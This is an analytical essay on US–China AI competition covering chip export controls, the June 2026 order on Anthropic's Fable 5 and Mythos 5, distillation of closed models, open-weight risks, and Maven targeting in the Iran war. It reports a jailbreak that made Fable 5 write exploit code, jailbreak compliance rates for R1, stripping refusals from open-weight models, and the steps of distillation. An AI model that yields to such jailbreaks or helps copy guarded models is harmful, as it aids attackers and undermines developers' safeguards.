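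Chinese designers can also evade the controls by ordering restricted chips from a foreign factory that doesn't know whom they are for. Under the 2023 revision, factories had to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and CSET expected this to make evasion much harder. A year later the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a chip it had made for that customer was found in a Huawei AI processor. BIS has since required factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the designer can show otherwise.

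### Renting chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule

Renting chips was easier, and for a long time it was mostly legal. The 2023 revision stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their own overseas data centres, but CSET pointed out that they could still rent the same chips from cloud companies headquartered in other countries, including the United States. The chips stayed in Singapore or Malaysia while the Chinese customer sent its data and received a trained model over the internet.

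BIS moved against this in November 2026, four years after the first controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it required a licence to send or transfer advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that the exporter knows will supply a "significant" volume of compute to Chinese companies or to companies from other countries under arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a TPP of 12,000,000 in total. For the H200 that means

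12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A Chinese customer could therefore use up to 757 H200s at one site, or about 95 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, without triggering the requirement. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same 8-bit speed as the H200. That cluster had a TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the new threshold. A company can't avoid the requirement by spreading its work over several sites, because data centres that share workloads over a network count as one.

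The licence requirement applies to chips, but its purpose is to control the rental of computing power. American export law gives BIS power over the movement of goods, software and technology, but that power less clearly covers renting out a computer. BIS instead regulates the rental business indirectly, by making the licence depend on how a data centre will use its chips. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get one, so the rule will not have its full effect until mid-February 2027.

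One large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat. But the chips that run them can also train language models, so enforcement will depend on whether data centres know what their customers are running.

BIS also began to require licences for direct shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The requirement revives part of the purpose of the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports to most of the world, but applies only to these five countries.

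Officials were worried about cases like that of Megaspeed International, a data-centre operator in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported suspicions that it had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Even if these allegations are correct, it may be hard to say whether Megaspeed broke the rules in force at the time. BIS's new rule includes statements about which earlier rental arrangements were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster calls those statements "contestable".

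The rule was unusual in its authorship as well as its reach. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the government's new term for AI in general, "super intelligence". A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This suggests that the swings in policy partly reflect which officials had more influence, since the Commerce Department had opened the way for H200 sales only ten months before.

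Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls than the president wanted, though its legislation has moved more slowly than its members' statements. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race". In December 2025 negotiators dropped a proposal from the annual defence bill that would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers first, though BIS put a similar condition into its January rule. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over rented computing, and a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip sales to China as it can block arms sales. On 3 December 2026 the Washington Sun reported that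 lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the next defence bill and seeking Trump's approval.

### China's answers

China has responded by restricting its own exports, building up its chip industry and discouraging its companies from buying American chips.

The link between American moves and Chinese responses is clearest in minerals. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it required licences for exports of seven rare earths, this time in response to Trump's tariffs, and within weeks some car factories ran short of magnets. On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its sanctions to companies at least half owned by those on its lists, China announced much wider controls. These would have covered foreign products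 containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and exports for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses would have faced special scrutiny.

Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each government suspended its latest measure for a year. China had copied the American method, including the claim to regulate goods made in other countries, and the method had worked. The United States can't quickly replace Chinese rare earths, and China can't quickly replace Nvidia's chips. This is an economic security dilemma, since each side's restrictions left that side more exposed to the other.

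China relies mainly on Huawei for chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,500, about four-fifths of the H200's, and Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated in 2025 that this system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system and used about four times the electricity. A country with plenty of spare power can accept the extra electricity use, but making enough chips is harder, because Chinese factories lack the best lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

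More surprisingly, Beijing discouraged companies from buying American chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them, which Nvidia denied. Officials pressed companies to justify buying the H20, and in September they told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator had some reason for suspicion, since some members of Congress wanted to require location tracking in exported chips, but the pressure also guaranteed customers for Huawei.

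### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match each leading American model, according to an index of ability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many test results. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

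Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 seems to show that China is much closer, with a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores has meaning. Suppose the American model has 1,500 points and the Chinese one 1,460. The gap is 2.7 percent, and voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, voters' preferences would be the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how far behind China is. The votes do show that people asking everyday questions often can't tell which model is stronger, which is compatible with a lag of seven or eight months on difficult work.

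The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in December 2026 that the gap in compute was tenfold. If the compute behind the largest models grows fourfold a year, which is close to its rate over the past decade, a tenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. That is much longer than eight months, but Chinese laboratories can narrow the gap in their finished models by devoting more of their chips to training and fewer to serving customers, learning from published research, and renting chips abroad. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

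Much of the effect of a compute shortage also doesn't show up in test scores. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips may produce one excellent model, but it can run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and run fewer AI agents. This matters more as laboratories use AI to do their own research. Compute is also an early indicator, since the chips a company gets this year will train next year's models. The compute gap is the most direct measure of what the controls do, while the lag in months is a better measure of what China can do now.

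### Whether the controls work

People in the industry provide some of the best evidence that the controls slow China down. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In November 2026 the Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate, because it wants the rule relaxed. But the fact that it rents chips abroad suggests that it can't get equally good ones in China.

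Opponents have argued since the controls began that they speed up the growth of the industry they are meant to hold back. In its 2023 revision of the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to a constituent's warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods it blocked. BIS replied that it shared the concern and would keep the controls as focused as possible. CSET also expected more pressure on Chinese companies to find domestic alternatives, and considered it an open question how much the controls would slow China's military.

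DeepSeek's V3 supports both arguments. The company wrote its own software to get around the H800's slow connections and trained a model close to the American frontier for a small fraction of the usual cost. This fits Chan's view that the controls encouraged efficiency. But efficient methods don't remove the need for chips, since a laboratory with both will do better than one with only the methods, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American competitors can use them too. Its success is also poor evidence of how strict later rules were, because the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023.

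Edelman is probably right that China would have sought its own chips anyway. The government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan made domestic chips a national goal in 2015. The American controls gave Chinese technology companies, which had preferred to buy from Nvidia, a reason to cooperate with this effort. Chinese officials kept pushing for self-reliance even after Washington offered H20s again in July 2025, which suggests that this change will last. Loosening the controls may therefore give China more compute for a few years without restoring the dependence that Lutnick hoped for.

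The two arguments are mostly about different periods. Controls can hold back Chinese models in the 2020s and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. The first effect matters more if AI will transform military and economic power within a few years, and the second matters more if the contest will last decades. People's different expectations about this timing probably explain more of the disagreement than any fact about chips does.

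In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead, provided every team knows how strong the others are. But BIS requires nothing of American developers in return for holding back their Chinese competitors, so the developers can use any extra months for precautions or for building more powerful models.

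## Controls on AI models

Chip controls limit the models a rival can build, but they do not stop it from using, copying or stealing models built by others. Since 2025 the US government has tried several ways to address this and has abandoned some of them.

### The first control on model weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters, or weights, and enough chips can run the model without its developer. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, also created an export-control category for weights, numbered 4E091. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limited the category to advanced closed models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a licence to send weights anywhere in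 the world if training them had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and that BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. About 30,000 H200 chips running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed could perform that many operations in a little over three months.

The control would mainly have affected where American developers could keep and run their own models, because anyone stealing a model would not apply for a licence. The Trump administration shelved the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", and BIS removed category 4E091 in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported. In the meantime, the administration imposed a far broader control on one company's models.

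### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

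Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair such flaws before attackers had a similar model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to Mythos to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

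A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws, and fixes have been slow. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic justified the project partly by rivalry between states. It named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks, and said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. But it would have had good reason to withhold Mythos even without hostile states, because criminals can use the same flaws. Anthropic estimated that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year. Rivalry explains the refusal to the Chinese think tank better than it explains the decision to keep the model from the public.

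### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone that night.

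The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that makes a model's safeguards fail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up only a few minor flaws.

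Anthropic later tested its claim on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test. If the result is right, this jailbreak gave China nothing it lacked. The government's best reply is that one successful jailbreak makes others more likely, and that a severe enough one would give the public the abilities of Mythos.

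The dispute lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. According to the department's letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a licence is "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

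Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained restricted because Anthropic chose which customers could use it and coordinated with the government, not because a licence was required. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5.

Fear of China does not explain the details of the order well. The order cut off British hospitals but left American criminals free to use a model whose safeguards the government believed had failed. This would be expected if officials used export law, which can restrict foreigners but not citizens, because they had no general law on dangerous models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) mentions a suspicion that officials singled out Anthropic because of its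 quarrel with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. However, officials' caution did extend beyond Anthropic, since another American developer agreed on 26 June, at the government's request, to release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners.

The episode also counts against the prediction that rivalry weakens safeguards. A government that often talks about winning the AI race took the country's best public model off the market, and the model returned with more safeguards. But the interruption was short, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

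### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert, identifies two legal grounds for the June order. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

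Answering a foreigner's question with an AI model probably does not count as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who uses Fable over the internet never receives its weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The House vote for the Remote Access Security Act also implies that many members thought BIS had no power over remote access.

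Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the order legally plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer could meet that definition if it contained working code for a cyberattack. This argument supports controlling some answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

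Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a second argument, that giving a rival access to a model amounts to slowly releasing the model itself, because the rival could use its answers to train a copy. The essay rejects this by comparing models with ordinary software. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

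On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the case.

### How allies reacted

Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web (2026). NATO and the European organisations that had joined Project Glasswing lost access without notice. The European Commission warned that American controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

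Politicians who agree on little else called for Europe to have its own AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists among them the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. French leaders wanted more support for Mistral, the only European company with serious hopes of building frontier models. They made these statements within days of a shock, and a European frontier model would still need American chips. But the controls gave Europeans a concrete example of the risk of relying on American suppliers, which they had previously worried about in the abstract.

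The order also helped Chinese developers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did, which gave foreign customers an alternative outside American controls. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* overstates the case, at least for closed models, when it argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint and that software has none. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the order took effect within hours. But Anthropic had no way to tell one user from another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that its business customers had the same problem, because many had built Fable into tools that foreign employees used without logging in to it.

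### How distillation works

A rival that can send questions to a closed model can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the one in training the student. Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but a company can also use it to copy a competitor's model.

1. It writes or collects a large number of questions about the skills it wants, such as programming.
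2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve customers in China, so a Chinese company would use resellers or accounts registered elsewhere.
3. It runs the code, checks the mathematics and throws away the answers that fail.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one word at a time.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability p to each word the teacher wrote, and training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total of −ln p over all the words. A word with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total, but only 0.5 if training raises its probability to 0.6. The student learns most when the teacher's answers include its reasoning, which is partly why American companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

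Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can be very effective. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training a mid-sized Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. The trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on the examples.

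Distillation is hard to detect because each request looks like ordinary use. A question about a programming error could come from a student, a bank or a laboratory that is collecting training data. Someone who spreads the questions over thousands of accounts can keep each account's use at a normal level, and a reseller can mix them with the traffic of real customers. The teacher model's owner can't see the training that follows, so it has to look for indirect signs, such as accounts that share a payment method or send near-identical requests at the same times. Inspecting the finished student model doesn't reliably show whether distillation took place either, because a model can pick up a competitor's phrases, or even its name, from the AI-written text that now fills the web.

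### R1, Kimi K3 and the accusation of September 2026

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download it, and it performed close to the level of OpenAI's best public model at the time. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. OpenAI soon said that it had seen signs of distillation from its models. DeepSeek later replied that its training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not collected such answers deliberately.

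The most detailed public evidence came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls against them, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind its accusation.

Even if the figures are accurate, distillation explains only part of China's progress. If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation can improve particular skills in a model that has already had broad training, but it doesn't replace that training or the chips it requires. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to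 DeepSeek, far fewer than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's own experiment. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived alarm in Washington. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself, but the complaint is that the companies broke the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic, which restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competing models.

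The importance of distillation is still disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better, because Chinese laboratories have published efficient methods that work without copying American models.

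Companies would distil their competitors' models even if the United States and China were not rivals, because it saves money. Because they are rivals, intelligence agencies now treat distillation that breaches a contract as a threat to national security. Companies and the government have few good remedies. An American company can close accounts, but it would have trouble enforcing its terms of service in a Chinese court. To use export law against distillation, the government would probably need the theory behind the June order, that access to a model is an export.

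### The dispute over open-weight models

The Trump administration encourages American companies to release open-weight models and warns about Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It also told officials to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The two policies are consistent if the aim is for the world to rely on American technology, but harder to reconcile if the concern is misuse, since a downloaded American model is just as useful to a hacker as a Chinese one.

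Some worries about Chinese models concern the online service rather than the model itself. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later, largely because the company stores users' data in China. A bank that runs the downloaded model on its own computers sends no data there. Other worries concern the model itself. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. This difference matters less for skilled attackers than for ordinary users, because skilled attackers can train the refusals out of any open-weight model, American or Chinese.

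American export law does little to restrict open-weight models from either country. The regulations generally exempt published software, and category 4E091 also excluded open-weight models. The law was therefore strictest about the models that companies already guarded most closely. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening, but no government could have withdrawn the open-weight R1. This is an advantage for many foreign customers, and the June order gave them a new reason to prefer models that the American government cannot switch off.

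The danger grows as open-weight models get better at hacking. If China's lag of seven or eight months on general tests also applies to hacking, a Chinese developer could match Mythos Preview around the end of 2026 and might publish the weights. The German Marshall Fund did not expect Chinese models to match the newer Mythos 5 soon, so defenders may have longer. Restricting access to Mythos protects the world's software only until a comparable model's weights are published, so the benefit depends on how many flaws software maintainers fix before then.

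## Military AI programmes in the United States and China

The United States and China are both putting AI into their armed forces, while the United States tries to keep advanced chips and models away from China. Outsiders can follow the American programmes more closely because the Pentagon publishes much of its budget and has used its systems in a war. The evidence about China is mostly speeches, tenders, patents and parades, which are a better guide to the army's aims than to its current capabilities.

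### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy, the Pentagon's third in four years according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defence Department, treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He gave several orders to match:

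- The newest commercial models must reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing, certification, contracting and hiring.
- Seven projects must give their first demonstrations within six months. Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with AI, Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and strikes, and GenAI.mil gives commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff.
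- New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, a demand that soon led to a dispute with Anthropic.

Hegseth's memo is strong official evidence for the prediction that rivalry weakens safeguards, because he treats testing as an obstacle and gives a race as the reason. But an order to remove barriers doesn't show which tests, if any, have been skipped, and the memo doesn't name China or any other country as the opponent.

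### Replicator and its successor

In August 2023, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved the programme to Special Operations Command in late 2025 after it struggled to meet its targets, and that the Wall Street Journal had exposed a series of test failures. A commentary in Defense One (2026) also blames the programme's problems on its lack of a permanent home and steady funding.

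Its successor is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion. Part of that increase probably comes from combining existing kinds of work, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the wider request for technology and autonomy as follows.

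| Purpose | Request ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| AI data centres and other computing | 46.0 |
| Buying drones for use in the air, at sea and on land | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supply networks for drones | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.5 |
| Drone operators, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (classified) | 2.4 |
| Extra money for the AI strategy's projects | 0.5 |
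| Total | 102.5 |

The total defence request includes a combined $53.4 billion for computing, the classified programme, the strategy's projects and the software for cooperating drones. This is 3.7 percent of the request, compared with Scharre's estimate of about 1 percent.

The Pentagon is unlikely to get most of this money, because all $102.5 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on defence spending, said that Congress was out of time to pass one (Beinart, *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation*, 2026).

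The ordinary spending bills provide far less money. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The Senate bill, as described in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, would give the group an additional $3 billion, 13 times its 2026 budget but less than 6 percent of the request. Congress wants more drones but gives priority to refilling missile stocks, and the same bill has $40.6 billion for long-term missile contracts.

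### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

The best-documented American military AI is the Maven Smart System. It is decision-support software, which gives commanders information, targets or options but leaves the decision to people. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone video. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir then became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describe the main steps.

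1. Satellites, drones, radars, intercepted communications and documents supply data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. This is the first human check.
4. The system puts the object on a map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. A language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the Iran war, can answer questions about the data and look for patterns across thousands of detections.
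5. Commanders can ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of importance.
6. An algorithm compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and recommends some of them.
7. Officers review the target and the proposed attack, and one of them orders the strike. This is the second human check.
8. After the attack, the system uses damage reports to produce a new list.

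According to a Guardian report cited by The Decoder, Maven also uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. This assessment could help a military lawyer, but it means the software supplies part of the case that people are supposed to judge.

Human checks catch some errors better than others. An analyst who compares a yellow box with the picture can see that a supposed missile launcher is a lorry. But the picture may not show that a former barracks is now a clinic, and the officer who approves the strike may have only the same picture and the same outdated record. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output.

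In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had then made it five times faster again. None of these figures comes with an error rate. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of judgement or rigour, but it relied partly on Palantir's own documents.

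### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI to sort through data "in seconds", but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

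It is unclear how many of the targets Maven found. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested hundreds, but many others may have come from lists that planners drew up before the war.

Some claims about Maven's speed are much larger. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it had language models, up from fewer than 100. It also quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the product, as saying that one person had done in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. That would be at least a 650-fold saving in labour, compared with about 100-fold in the exercises.

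If the figure of 5,000 is right, American forces struck about 7 percent as many targets on an average day as Maven could process, so finding targets no longer limited the pace of the bombing. Officers could have spent longer checking fixed sites without striking fewer of them, although a mobile launcher may drive away while they check.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, most of them children, while a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. The building had once been part of a military base. According to a preliminary American assessment, intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school, and it ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

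In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Later reports gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review as saying that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. This is a weaker finding than the one in the headline. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, thinks that a person made the final decision.

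These accounts can all be true. People failed to update a record, Maven turned the record into a recommendation, and other people approved it. The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Maven may have contributed to the mistake at Minab by leaving people less time to notice it.

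Rivalry with China explains little of this. The cuts hit the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, and Hegseth's stated priority was "lethality", which he would probably have pursued whatever China was doing with AI. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could catch some errors of this kind, for example by flagging a building on the target list that public maps show as a school.

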